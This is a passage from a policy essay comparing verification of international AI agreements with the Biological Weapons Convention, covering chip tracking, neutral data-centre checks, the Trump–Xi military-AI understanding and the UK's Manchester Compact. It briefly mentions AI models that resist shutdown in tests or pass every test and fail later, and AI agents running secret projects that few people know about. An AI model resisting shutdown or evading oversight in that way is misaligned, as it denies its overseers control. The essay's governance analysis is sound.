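- sensors that measure such things as power use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer should eventually provide separate evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat several. The paper covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The paper predicts that cheats could get around the three technical layers until there is substantial progress.

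The other three layers could start sooner because they rely on people, but Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent. Its tens of thousands of workers kept the programme secret for many years. AI developers may also need fewer people in future. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in November 2026 that companies already use AI to develop new models, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). If AI agents do most of the work on a secret project, fewer people will know enough to reveal it.

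*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. The report found rules on AI-enabled weapons much harder to verify, with "very limited" verification possible today and only "limited" verification after the same effort.

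The main scheme is meant to let a state prove its compliance without revealing secrets. Hardware in the state's data centre would produce a short code for each piece of data, which would make later changes to the data detectable without disclosing its contents. The state would later send the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured. Computers there would check that the data matched the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

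If this worked, it would ease the conflict between openness and secrecy that troubled the biological protocol. A computer can release only a single answer, whereas a human visitor to a drug plant remembers what he has seen. Both sides would still have to trust the building, its hardware and its software. According to the report, new features inside chips would be slow to introduce, and it prefers existing chip features or separate devices that engineers might develop within months. It also warns that none of this will happen without political will.

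The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, goes further. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on training, a system for tracking chips, and a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. MIRI believes these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now. It admits that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not exist.

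The research ban is the part of an AI agreement most like biological weapons control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might enforce such a ban but leaves open exactly which research it would cover. One candidate is work on training a model across many scattered sites, because success would make counting chips less useful. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden from permitted ideas, often among researchers using ordinary computers, which could be even harder than judging what a fermenter is for.

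A more modest proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would let development above a computing threshold continue under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. This would intrude less on research, but governments would have to accept one another's auditors or trust one another's reports.

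All these schemes depend on a right of access that states have not granted. Georgetown Security Studies Review made the same point about President Trump's proposal to use AI to check compliance with the Convention, arguing that software cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The best argument against using the Convention as a precedent is that large-scale AI is limited by the supply of chips, which a government cannot grow from a sample as it could a pathogen. Harack and colleagues therefore consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms, although they warn that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised chips. An AI agreement could also begin with two countries, without the bargain over trade and technology that complicated the talks in Geneva.

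Nuclear arms control may then be a better guide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found plausible similarities between verifying nuclear and AI agreements, including the need to count dual-use items across a whole country and to protect secrets from a capable rival. But it judged that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, and so would be less willing to pay for costly checks.

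The nuclear comparison has its own weakness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by physically measuring their warheads, but no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. In this respect, AI may also be harder to verify than biology. A scientist who knows which germ is in a tank knows a good deal about the danger, but a developer with complete access to a model may not know how dangerous it is.

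In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis rejects the premise of most of these comparisons. He argues that AI is not a weapon, that governments can deal with its effects on weapons by amending existing treaties, and that calls for a separate agreement are premature. His approach would suit the problem of AI helping someone make a germ weapon, though the Convention that would have to handle it still has no inspectors. It would not deal with the risk of losing control of AI, because there is no existing treaty on that risk to amend.

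The analogy is strongest on politics. American officials in 2001 worried about exposing defensive work and company secrets, and both concerns apply to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that relies on its lead for security has a reason to refuse inspections even if they work.

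The Convention is therefore a poor guide to whether inspectors could verify a limit on large training runs today. It is a better guide to how hard it is to police research, and to what a leading power may do when it thinks verification would do it more harm than good.

### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

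The next day Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. There was no joint written text. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version could allow a drone to choose its own target in a small attack. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

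At present, outsiders could check almost none of it. Each country's intelligence service might learn something about the other's command systems, but no international body has a role in checking them. Even an inspector who saw an officer approve an attack could not tell whether the officer had considered the decision or accepted the computer's advice without thought. The software could also change after the inspector left.

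This is the closest present parallel to 1972. As with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, leaders may give up little by making this promise, because they have their own reasons to keep control of their forces. The promise could still influence military planning. But if either side came to believe that faster, fully automatic weapons would win a war, the understanding would give the other no reliable warning. The safety channel is slightly easier to test, since each government can see whether the other answers, though not whether the answers are true.

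Verification is more promising for chips than for weapons, but trade policy may make chips harder to count. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds in building its own chips, American sales records will be a poorer guide to how much computing power it has, and a future agreement will depend more on inspectors in Chinese factories and data centres.

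### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will seek agreement on the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". These are broad aims, and some would be much easier to check than others.

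| Guardrail | What someone could check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can see when it goes wrong and step in | Whether a model fails particular tests or resists shutdown in them; not that it will always behave | Evaluators with access to the model |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Whether a report arrived on time; its completeness is harder to judge | Regulators, with help from whistleblowers |
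| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Whether the experts received the access they asked for | The experts themselves |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | The security around a model; the rest is too general | Security auditors |

The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to verify. In a letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Evaluators can find failures, but a model that passes every test may still fail later. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. These standards may turn some of the aims into testable rules.

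The third guardrail comes closest to what the UN's Scientific Advisory Board means by AI verification. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes this as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. But Burnham's experts would check developers, while the biological protocol was mainly for states to check one another. An agreement on company audits would not necessarily open military laboratories to inspection or prevent a government from protecting a favoured firm.

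The compact also needs the countries where the leading AI developers are based. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, stresses that Britain must bring in the United States and China. Most governments gave up on the biological protocol after the United States rejected it, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would resist binding global rules. The G20 works by consensus, so a text that every member accepts may be too vague to verify.

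Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order affects verification because evaluators without legal powers depend on a company's consent, much as the protocol's visitors would have depended on their hosts. Burnham has offered companies the institute's help with independent testing, so some checks could begin without a treaty.

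Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies and deliberate attempts to defeat the proposed methods. Britain could hold such a trial at a data centre, with engineers hiding a forbidden training run for inspectors to find. The biological trials of the 1990s apparently included no test of this kind.
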